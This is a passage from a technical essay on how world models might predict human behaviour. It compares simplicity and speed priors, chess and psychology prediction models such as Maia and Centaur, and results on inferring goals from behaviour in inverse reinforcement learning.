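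A physics model would still need a way to get from particles to words. Hutter includes this step in the program that describes the observer, and makes the same point about astronomy. Putting the Sun at the centre simplifies the planets' orbits but requires an extra calculation to say where they appear in our sky, so it shortens the whole description only if it saves more bits than the calculation adds. Hutter doesn't say how many bits it would take to find a sentence, or an umbrella, among particles, but the number would have to be very large to outweigh the savings over a sizeable corpus.

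If computation carries no penalty, I think the argument from short physics succeeds. A simplicity prior penalises detail only when the hypothesis has to spell it out. The posterior would contain vast numbers of versions of whole brains, each weighted by how well it fits the data.

### What running time costs

The next step is to penalise computation time. To isolate its effect, suppose a coarse model and a simulation have the same program length. The coarse model takes 2^20 steps, about a million, and the simulation takes 2^100, which would require 40,000 years at 10^18 steps a second. The simulation predicts each action 0.5 bits better.

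| Prior | Head start of the coarse model | Actions until the simulation catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | none | 0 |
| Speed prior | 80 bits | 160 |
| Schmidhuber's original | 80 bits | about 80 |
| Hard limit of 2^60 steps | simulation excluded | never |

The speed prior subtracts log₂ of each program's running time, which is 100 bits for the simulation and 20 for the coarse model. The simulation gains half a bit per action by predicting better, so it offsets the 80-bit difference after 160 actions. Under Schmidhuber's original speed prior it needs only 80 actions, because counting program length twice also counts every bit of log loss twice.

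The 80-bit penalty applies only once. If both theories keep using the same number of steps per action, doubling the length of the record doubles both running times and leaves their ratio at 2^80, but the simulation's gain in prediction keeps growing. A logarithmic penalty can therefore delay the point at which the simulation is favoured but can't rule it out, even though nobody could ever run it. The hard limit excludes the simulation however much evidence supports it.

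Because the penalty is logarithmic, some absurdly long computations receive only a small one. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 arrangements, or about 2^572. A search that visited each arrangement once would incur a penalty of about 572 bits, the length of a sentence with about 70 letters.

Whether the speed prior also allows a simulation of the whole universe depends on the physics. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms and has existed for around 10^61 of the shortest time steps that physicists consider meaningful. If each atom needed one update per time step, the simulation would take about 10^141 updates, a penalty of only 468 bits. But the known general methods for simulating quantum physics exactly take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. For n particles with two states each, the quantum state alone consists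 of 2^n numbers, so the penalty is at least n bits. A brain has about 10^26 atoms, and no corpus of human text is anywhere near large enough to offset a penalty of 10^26 bits.

The argument from short physics therefore holds under a speed prior only if what quantum physics predicts can be computed with much less computation. Schmidhuber assumes it can. Following the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, he supposes that a simple deterministic program computes the universe, including what looks like quantum randomness. Then even specifying the branch would take no extra bits. Hutter compares this to the digits of π, which look like coin flips and take a bit each to specify until somebody recognises them. Nobody has found such a program for quantum events.

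The usual way to save time is to simulate something larger than particles, such as neurons or thoughts. But then the short program no longer supplies the details. The simulation again needs many bits, because it has to include how neurons behave and how the person's neurons are connected, whether this information is written down directly or inferred from data.

### When speed counts against the coarse model

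A coarse model can also be slow. "He takes the shortest route" is a short theory of a courier with 20 parcels to deliver, but there are 20! possible delivery orders, which is about 2^61. Trying every order incurs a time penalty of 61 bits under the speed prior and exceeds the hard limit of 2^60 steps.

A rival theory describes the courier by his habits. He goes to the nearest remaining address, avoids crossing the river twice and leaves the flats until evening, when people are home. Suppose this theory takes 40 bits more to write down than the shortest-route theory but only 2^9 steps to compute. Its extra length and time penalty total 49 bits, against 61 for the shortest-route theory. If both theories fit his deliveries equally well, the simplicity prior favours the shortest-route theory by 40 bits and the speed prior favours the habit theory by 12.

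A cleverer algorithm could change the result again. One standard method finds the best route through every subset of the stops and builds up from there, which takes about 2^29 steps. If the extra code is shorter than 20 bits, the optimal courier is ahead under the speed prior too. The time penalty therefore depends on the best planning method anyone has found, as well as on the goal. (Whether a predictor has to search for the optimal action at all is a separate question.)

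Orseau and colleagues met a version of this problem when comparing agents and devices. Their agents plan by solving the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible afterwards. The observer solves this equation outside the theory, so the time it takes never counts against the agent. If devices get a speed prior, it penalises every step they compute but not the agents' planning, so everything may start to look like an agent.

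To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each goal a prior weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. For the four balloons, this raises the penalty on a goal from two bits to four. The fix is crude because a goal's length has little to do with how hard it is to plan for. "Deliver the parcels in the order on the list" is about as long as "deliver the parcels by the shortest route", so both would get about the same extra penalty, but following the list takes 20 steps while trying every route takes 2^61. Adding the planner's actual running time to the agent's score would treat agents and devices alike.

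### The Scientist AI's implicit penalty

The prior that Bengio and colleagues describe for the Scientist AI depends on description length and doesn't include running time. They still expect the system to favour theories that need little computation, because of how it estimates likelihoods.

To weigh a theory, the system needs its likelihood, which is the probability of the data given that theory. Theories and data each describe only part of the world, so an exact calculation would have to sum over all the possibilities for the rest. A neural network estimates that sum instead. A highly detailed theory tends to concentrate its probability on a few possible configurations of the world, and a network with limited computing power will often fail to find them. The network then underestimates the likelihood, which lowers the theory's posterior probability.

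Their example is quantum physics. Its equations are short and work well for small systems, but the network can't get accurate predictions out of them for large molecules. The approximate posterior then favours the rules of chemistry, which are less general and less exact but usable. For still larger systems, it favours biology over chemistry. In Go, too, the theory is easier to state than to use, since the rules fit on one page of code but playing well takes a large neural network.

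The same reasoning seems to apply to psychology, though Bengio and colleagues don't extend the example that far. A theory of the commuter's neurons might predict a simple reflex, but it would be of little use for predicting whether she takes her umbrella, because the network couldn't work through billions of neurons. A theory of her wishes and beliefs would then displace neuroscience for the same reason that chemistry displaces physics. This could happen even if the neural theory were true and, with exact computation, far more accurate.

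Under the speed prior, more data eventually overcame the slow theory's penalty, but more data makes this penalty larger. In the earlier example, the simulation lost 0.7 bits per action and the coarse model lost 1.2. Suppose the network can extract only a blurred prediction from the simulation, with a loss of 1.3 bits per action. The simulation then falls another 0.1 bits behind the coarse model with every action, or 1,000 bits after 10,000 actions, and only more computing or a better approximation can help.

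Bengio and colleagues plan to use more computing, and they expect the network's answers to approach the correct probabilities as its computing budget grows. The penalty would shrink as this happens. A Scientist AI that describes people by their goals at one computing budget might therefore switch to more detailed models at a larger one, even if its prior and data stay the same.

The number of steps in a simulation matters less here than how hard its results are to approximate. Amortised prediction would let a network skip those steps, but only after training on examples produced by the simulation or by a stand-in that needs less computation. A theory that takes 2^100 steps can't be simulated in full, so its examples would have to come from a stand-in. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the pressure to limit computation counts against theories with hidden agendas, which matters for whether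 coarse models are safer.

The same level of description doesn't have to be best everywhere. Bengio and colleagues (2025) said that the choice of theory should depend on context, since an approximation may hold only within its own domain. Bengio and colleagues (2026) add that one causal model can contain several partly overlapping theories, as with physics and chemistry. Several of these theories remain competitive when data and computing are limited, and Bengio and colleagues give this as a reason to approximate the whole posterior. By the same logic, a world model could keep a coarse model of the commuter for most mornings and a more detailed one for when she is in a hurry.

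Hutter is less comfortable with such arrangements. He argues that when two theories make different predictions about the same thing, science needs a single simple theory that reconciles them, and he rejects averaging their predictions. Say the coarse model gives a 73% chance that she takes the umbrella, while the simulation gives 20% because someone has moved it into a cupboard. If the two theories have equal weight, the average is about 47%, which is too high if the cupboard matters and too low if it doesn't. Averaging is still right when we don't know which theory is correct, and Hutter suggests weighting all theories that fit the data by their length. But if the simulation is reliably better on mornings when the umbrella has moved, fixed weights will keep giving poor predictions on those mornings. The world model then needs a further theory about when each description applies, which takes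 extra bits and computing time.

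## Which kind of model predicts human behaviour more accurately?

The earlier examples assumed that a complete cognitive simulation of a person would have a half-bit lead per action, but nobody has built one. Researchers have tested less extreme models on millions of decisions that people made in chess games and psychology experiments. With enough data, the most accurate predictor is usually a device model, in this case a neural network that maps situations directly to choices.

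### Chess engines as models of chess players

A chess engine is an almost pure goal-based model. It has one goal, winning, and a planner that searches possible continuations. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) measured how often engines choose the move that a person played. They sorted games from the free chess site Lichess into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900 (the average on the site is about 1525). Each group supplied roughly 500,000 positions. They left out the opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

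Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, matched between 33% and 41% of human players' moves. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, matched 46% at best. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained the same kind of network as Leela's to predict the next human move instead of the best one, using 12 million games for each rating group. The resulting Maia models had peak accuracies of 50.8% to 52.9%, and each did best on players rated close to the players it was trained on. Even the least accurate combination, the model trained on 1900-rated players predicting the moves of 1100-rated players, matched 46%.

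Maia takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move, without searching for a winning line. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Chess sites weaken their engines by making them look less far ahead, but this did not make the engines better at predicting weak players. Stockfish's best score was 39.1% when it searched to depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5 and 41.1% at depth 15, and every version did better on strong players than on weak ones. The strongest version of Stockfish available is the best one for predicting even a fairly weak player, although it plays far better than the player does. Above depth 11, extra strength made almost no difference.

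The likely explanation is that a weakened engine makes different mistakes from the player's. Even beginners usually recapture a piece when that is the obvious move, so an engine that finds good moves predicts those correctly. Strengthening the engine further mostly helps it find moves that a beginner would miss. An engine that searches only five half-moves ahead finds lines that no beginner would consider but overlooks a simple threat just beyond that depth, whereas a beginner may overlook a bishop on the far side of the board. The 1100 and 1900 versions of Maia chose the same move in 65% of positions, while the 1100 version matched the strongest Stockfish in only 42%.

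This comparison somewhat disadvantages goal-based models, because accuracy depends only on a model's most probable move. If we put an engine's evaluations into the logit rule, the most probable move is the same for every positive β, so fitting β to human play can't raise the accuracy, though it could improve the log loss considerably.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes the related criticism that move accuracy ignores the natural variability of human decisions. Suppose that in some position 50% of players castle, 30% push a pawn and 20% retreat a knight. A model that predicts exactly those probabilities has an accuracy of 50%, and so does a model that is certain everyone will castle. Their log losses differ, at 1.49 bits for the first model and infinity for the second.

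### More parameters or more information?

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the newest version of Maia, and compared it with its predecessors on 884,049 positions from fast games. The original Maia needed a separate network for each rating group, while Maia-2 is a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie treats a game as a text made of moves and predicts the next move.

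| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI's general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

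Size alone doesn't explain these scores. The smallest Maia-3 does better than GPT-3.5 with one 35,000th of the parameters. Within the Maia-3 family, going from 5 to 79 million parameters adds only 1.7 points. Monroe and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a design that represents each square of the board separately and adapts to how the pieces move. They also found that accuracy rose substantially when the network was given the previous seven positions as well as the current one.

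*Otter* (2026) shows how much such information can matter. A version that saw only the current position matched 47.61% of moves, while the full version, which also used the clock and the history of the game, matched 55.23%. Maia-2, which has more parameters and more training data, scored 53.25%. That figure comes from Maia-2's own publication, so the gap between Otter's two versions is better evidence than the gap between Otter and Maia-2. A player with twenty seconds left chooses differently from one with five minutes, and a model can learn this without modelling how hurry affects thinking.

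Individual players are harder to predict than rating groups because there is less data on each one. According to *Matilda* (2026), fine-tuning Maia on one person's games adds 4 to 5 points of accuracy, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model is often better. At 30 to 40 moves a game, 5,000 games contain 150,000 to 200,000 decisions.

A method called Maia4All needs far fewer games to model a new player. It first learns the styles of a set of prototype players from around 2,500 games each, then describes the new player by their resemblance to the prototypes. *Matilda* reports that about 20 games are enough. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning added only half a point when there was little data. The prototypes play the same role as the shared machinery in the earlier example of 10,000 people.

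### A novice's moves without a novice's thinking

Maia-2's predictions change with the player's rating, which may be because it simulates what players of that rating notice. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Playing Dumb*, using more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at the lowest rating and the best move at the highest. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a fact about the board from the network's internal state, on 172 facts, including threats to particular pieces and the safety of the king.

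The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed across the eleven rating levels (standard deviation 0.57 points). When Maia-2 predicts that a novice will leave the queen to be captured, its internal state still encodes the threat to the queen.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which turns the internal state into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They trained it to choose the best move, which Maia-2 already found when set to its highest rating. On new positions with the rating set below 1200, retraining raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Amplifying internal features linked to the relevant facts raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

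Maia-2 predicts a novice's mistakes even though its internal state contains information that would have prevented them. Real novices might do the same, if they see the threat and then forget it while planning an attack. Nobody has measured whether novices' brains hold the same information, so these experiments can't show how far Maia-2's processing differs from theirs. They do show that a model can play like a novice while having knowledge that a novice lacks. A model with many millions of parameters can therefore reproduce human behaviour in detail without containing a detailed mechanism of human thought.

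### Choosing between gambles

Psychologists have proposed mechanisms for simpler decisions, such as choosing between two gambles. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) gathered people's choices on 9,831 such problems, compared with fewer than 300 in the largest earlier collection. They fitted theories of increasing flexibility to about 9,000 of the problems and tested them on the rest.

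Suppose the options are an 80% chance of 4 points and a certain 3 points. The first has the higher expected value, 3.2 points, but many people would take the certain 3. Expected utility theory can explain this if each extra point is worth less than the last. If the value of x points is √x, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the certain option 1.73. Prospect theory also allows for people misjudging probabilities. Someone who treats 80% as 70% values the gamble at 2.8 points even if every point is worth the same. Both theories are coarse agent models. Peterson and colleagues used the logit rule to turn the values the theories give each option into choice probabilities.

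In place of formulas that psychologists had chosen by hand, they used small neural networks to learn the best curve for value and for probability. They also trained an unconstrained network, which received all the numbers in both gambles and could combine them in any way. The scores give the share of problems on which a theory correctly predicted what most people would choose:

| Theory | How people may value a gamble | Majority choice predicted |
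|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One learned curve for payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Learned curves for payoffs and for probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, weighted according to the problem | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any way at all | 84.81% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so expected utility achieves nine tenths of the unconstrained network's improvement over chance. Most of the remaining improvement comes from accounting for context, since how much people value one gamble depends on what the other offers. Neither of the simpler theories includes this effect.

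The mixture of theories is a compact model that gives more weight to one pair of curves or the other depending on the payoffs and probabilities in both gambles. It predicts the majority choice slightly less often than the unconstrained network, but its squared error on new problems is about the same, and it needs less data to learn. Peterson and colleagues also adjusted the mixture to individual participants, and its squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory.

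BEAST, the theory closest to a cognitive simulation, describes a decision-maker who combines a gamble's expected value with the results of four kinds of mental simulation. It predicted choices better than every other theory when there was little data, but worse than the unconstrained network when there was a lot. Similarly, cumulative prospect theory, a popular variant of prospect theory, beat the plain version on small datasets and fell behind on larger ones. Both results fit the earlier description-length calculation. Peterson and colleagues suspect that a shortage of data has kept psychological theories simple, and that larger datasets will require more complex ones.

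### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues extended this approach from gambles to 160 psychology experiments on subjects including memory, learning and planning. They wrote each experiment out as text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on the 10% of participants whose choices they had left out of the training data.

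Centaur's log loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. Centaur therefore gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the comparison was possible, and it also predicted choices in several tasks it wasn't trained on.

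Whether this improvement justifies Centaur's size depends on how we measure the length of the model's description. Fine-tuning added about 105 million parameters, or 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. The average advantage over the specialised models, 0.13 nats or 0.19 bits per choice, would shorten the description of the whole dataset by only about 2 million bits. But the description of a trained network can be much shorter if, instead of listing the parameters, we state the training procedure and count the network's log loss as it learns, as Orseau and colleagues did with their device mixture in the gridworld. Llama's own 70 billion parameters also complicate the comparison, though a world model that reads text would need knowledge of language anyway.

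Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a model of human cognition, and many of its critics dispute this description more than the scores. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. One of Centaur's results partly answers the first objection, because it shows that what Centaur learned is fairly specific to people even though the training method is general. Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, and human participants had shown a similar gap.

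Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested what Centaur relies on by changing the text it receives in the four tasks on which it performs best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions, and when they replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. When they removed everything except the participant's earlier answers, it still beat the specialised models on two. They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand the tasks and uses superficial patterns, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

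The test with the order to answer J is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur predicts each choice from the participant's earlier choices, and those came from people who had received the real instructions. If someone told to answer J has repeatedly answered something else, a good model should predict that they will keep ignoring the order. The test with only the earlier answers is stronger evidence, because it removes all information about the task. Even so, people do tend to repeat themselves, and a model is right to use that tendency. The result still undermines the idea that Centaur makes its predictions by working through the task as a participant would.

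The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues have more direct evidence about mechanism. They found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported that people respond more slowly where Centaur's predictions are less certain. But they used a separate regression to turn that uncertainty into response times, so the result doesn't mean that Centaur goes through the steps that slow people down.

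In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said Liu and Ding's results shift the burden of proof but don't refute the wider programme, because they cover only four tasks and Centaur still does best with the original text. Binz and colleagues had not answered questions about the results when the article was published.

A smaller result from the original study may be the most useful one for a world model. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Binz and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to generate an explanation of the choices. According to this explanation, people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. On the Akaike information criterion, which combines log loss with a penalty for each fitted parameter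 (lower is better), this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

Binz and colleagues then found that in the choices Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't, people had gone against the majority to follow a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the rule's strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations, and its score improved to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. The comparison probably favours the new rule a little, because they revised it after seeing where the old one failed. Still, a one-sentence rule predicted these choices as well as a network with 70 billion parameters, though the researchers needed the network to find what the old rule was missing.

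### Models that make mistakes as people do

Simple rules like this one fall between perfect rationality and full simulation. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a more general model of this kind as a probabilistic program, which makes some of its choices at random. Their agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out an action it didn't intend. A few parameters control how far ahead it plans, how noisy its search is, and how often it makes the other two mistakes.

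Alanqary and colleagues tested how well the model matches the way people interpret others. Participants watched an agent and guessed its goal, and the researchers compared the guesses with the inferences that Bayes' rule gave under each model. In one maze, the agent wanted a red gem behind two locked doors. It used the one key it had on the first door without collecting the other keys and got stuck. Participants recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, and the model with limited planning gave the same answer at that point. Inferences under the logit model, whose agent plans perfectly and errs only in single moves, shifted towards a yellow gem because it was the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

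In a second task, the agent spelled words with lettered blocks. When it stacked "paer", participants and the full model inferred that it was aiming for "pear". The logit model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there. Across the sixteen sequences in each task, the full model's probabilities correlated with people's at 0.87 in the mazes and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than for any of the simpler models.

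The researchers designed the sequences to contain the kinds of mistake that their model includes, which gives it an advantage it might not have with ordinary behaviour. Simpler models still did slightly better on some sequences. When the agent only took a few wrong steps in the maze, models with random slips and no planning limits fitted people's guesses best. With the blocks, the logit model also handled short-sighted plans well, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to undo them, and such a brief error looks much like a slip.

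## Can goals and rationality be told apart from behaviour?

Alanqary and colleagues knew that the agent stuck in the maze wanted the red gem because they had programmed it. An observer of the commuter doesn't know her goals in advance. If she fails to get something, she may have gone about it badly or she may never have wanted it, so the observer has to infer her goals and her rationality together.

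Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an agent's goals and rationality can't be told apart from its behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π that specifies what the agent does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. They assume the best case for the observer, who already knows the whole policy, and so can predict every action, and only has to find out which pair produced it.

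By their first theorem, for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

### Salad over cake

Suppose the commuter can have salad or cake for lunch, and takes the salad. Here are four compatible pairs:

| Planner | Reward for salad | Reward for cake | What this says about her |
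|---|---|---|---|
| Takes salad, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She wanted exactly what she did |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She wanted cake and did the opposite |
| Takes what she likes best, unless colleagues are watching | 0.5 | 1 | She would rather have had cake but was embarrassed |

Somebody might seriously propose the last pair. The other three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and the same constructions work for her entire life. The indifferent planner then contains her whole policy and ignores the reward. The greedy planner receives a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does, so leaving her umbrella on the train in March was just what she wanted. Reversing both signs makes her life an unbroken series of failures. (The greedy pair is a relative of the earlier result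 that every deterministic behaviour is optimal for some goal.)

All four pairs predict salad, so the differences between them don't affect predictions of her lunch, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to help her. Suppose an assistant has to order for her, and rewards range from −1 to 1. If it orders salad and she wanted only cake, she loses 2, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible regret. Her behaviour rules out no reward function, so watching her doesn't lower that bound.

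### Why a simplicity prior doesn't help

Description length counted against the circling triangle's contrived beliefs, but it doesn't count against these pairs, because they are short. Running any compatible planner on its reward function produces the policy, so the shortest pair can't be much shorter than the policy. A few extra bits also turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If the policy takes 100,000 bits and each conversion takes 30, no pair can be shorter than 99,970 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 100,030.

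Goals can still compress behaviour. The shortest program for the commuter's policy may well describe her as trying to stay dry and eat healthily. The indifferent planner can contain the same program, plus an instruction to ignore any reward it receives. This description is still short and predicts her behaviour just as well, but it no longer separates her goal from her way of pursuing it.

Sign reversal is a problem even for sensible pairs of planner and reward function. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and its description is only slightly longer, if at all, so simplicity can't clearly separate a reasonable account of what the agent wants from its exact opposite.

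These results depend on the language in which we write the pairs. In an artificial language, the string "0" could stand for the true planner and reward, with every other pair extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring the language to be c-reasonable, meaning that the conversions they use lengthen a pair by at most c bits. How small c has to be is a matter of judgement, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. If reversing both signs adds ten bits, a Bayesian with a simplicity prior favours the original pair by 1,024 to 1. Observations never change those odds, because both pairs give every observation the same probability. The preference therefore comes entirely from the choice of language. For example, a language with a short word for "maximise" and a long one for "minimise" gives a higher prior to pairs described with "maximise".

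Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible pairs are considerably longer than the degenerate ones, which would make the posterior strongly favour the degenerate pairs. They argue that a sensible pair must specify how much of each choice is bias, which can't be read off the policy. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair has to include the size of each effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the line between preference and error depends on who draws it, specifying one particular line takes extra bits.

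Counting computing time makes little difference. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider Levin's measure and a stricter one that adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy, so neither measure penalises it. The greedy planner seems slower because it checks every available action, and each check runs the policy again. With ten dishes on the menu, it runs the policy ten times, which adds 3.3 bits on Levin's measure. Even this penalty nearly disappears if planners have access to the reward function's source code, because the greedy planner can then detect that the code only checks for the policy's own choice, and run the policy once.

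Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three standard pairs, but using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest can split the complexity in any proportion, including equally.

### Ambiguities that more environments can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, has long dealt with milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change what an agent prefers. Other ambiguities matter more, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its counterpart in economics.

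Suppose we know that the commuter follows the logit rule, how much she discounts the future and how her actions affect the world. Her behaviour still leaves open any change to the reward of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation and h is any function of the situation. If h is 5 for the canteen and 0 elsewhere, she gets a bonus for walking in and later pays it back with interest. The two cancel, so she behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that nothing else remains open under these assumptions, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to continuous situations and actions, apart from rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

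In one member of this family, which is close to the greedy pair, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. If she takes salad 80% of the time, salad gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 and cake gets ln 0.2 = −1.61, and the logit rule with β = 1 returns exactly 80% for salad. The value of her future is then zero in every situation, as if she never looked ahead, because the reward already accounts for all her planning.

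A second environment helps here, because the bonus and the repayment cancel only if the world works in a particular way. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same idea but excludes agents that never choose at random, since their choices show only which option they prefer. If an agent instead chooses salad 80% of the time and cake 20%, the split also shows how much more it values salad.

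Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity survives any number of environments, because the policy already covers them all and the indifferent planner reproduces it in each.

Beliefs add further unknowns. Rawat and Rust count 10 numbers in a policy for ten situations and two actions, but 211 in the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it. Economists usually assume some of these to infer the others. Professional tennis servers presumably want to win the game, so researchers could infer what they believe about their chances from where they serve. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that choices can also reveal mistaken beliefs if the utilities are known and people ration their attention as the model assumes. A theorem described in *Math for AI safety* (2026) assumes that an agent responds nearly optimally to every local change in its environment,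 and shows that such an agent reveals an approximate causal model of that environment.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any planner simple enough to write down will describe people somewhat inaccurately. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how much this inaccuracy distorts the inferred reward. They measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite.

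A wrong β does no harm, because it only rescales the reward. But an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the model of how the world responds to actions, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated. For the logit rule and every other planner that responds continuously to rewards, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can push the distance almost to 1.

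Suppose the commuter barely cares what she eats. With β = 1, she takes salad 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if cake is better by 0.01. A measurement error of half a percentage point reverses her inferred preference. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which are probably rare. Their scale also counts a faint preference in the wrong direction as much as a strong one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures success by how well an agent performs with the inferred reward. Its conclusion is milder, because it finds that the inferred reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour if that behaviour fits some reward near the true one.

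### Four ways to add information

Most of the field assumes noisy rationality, which makes the reward recoverable up to the bonuses above. But the data can't show that this assumption is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some chance is noisily rational for some reward. So if people aren't noisily rational, the method still returns a precise reward, but it may not be theirs. Similarly, in economics, *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) proves that every dataset is consistent with rational choice if people's preferences may affect which options they face, as when cake lovers avoid the salad bar.

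Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume less in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They specify no planner, only a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. If the rewards for salad and cake add up to 1, and the commuter's choice of salad is at most 0.2 worse than the best choice, then salad is worth at least 0.4. Other people's choices narrow the range further. The limit has to come from outside the data, and if it is 1, every reward remains possible.

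A planner can also include specific flaws. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had language models play games about sharing money and protecting a common resource. Their planner has five adjustable weaknesses: imprecise choice, discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action and choosing at random. A model that contributes little may be selfish or short-sighted, and a higher estimate of one lowers the estimate of the other. Allowing for flaws improved predictions of new choices, and what they inferred in one game helped with predictions in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires did not consistently help. Unlike observers of people, Abels and colleagues could compare the inferred preferences with what they had told the models to value, and the two broadly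 matched.

Another option is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a neural network to plan as the demonstrator does. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But a network that can learn biases plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers should combine learning with what psychologists know about bias.

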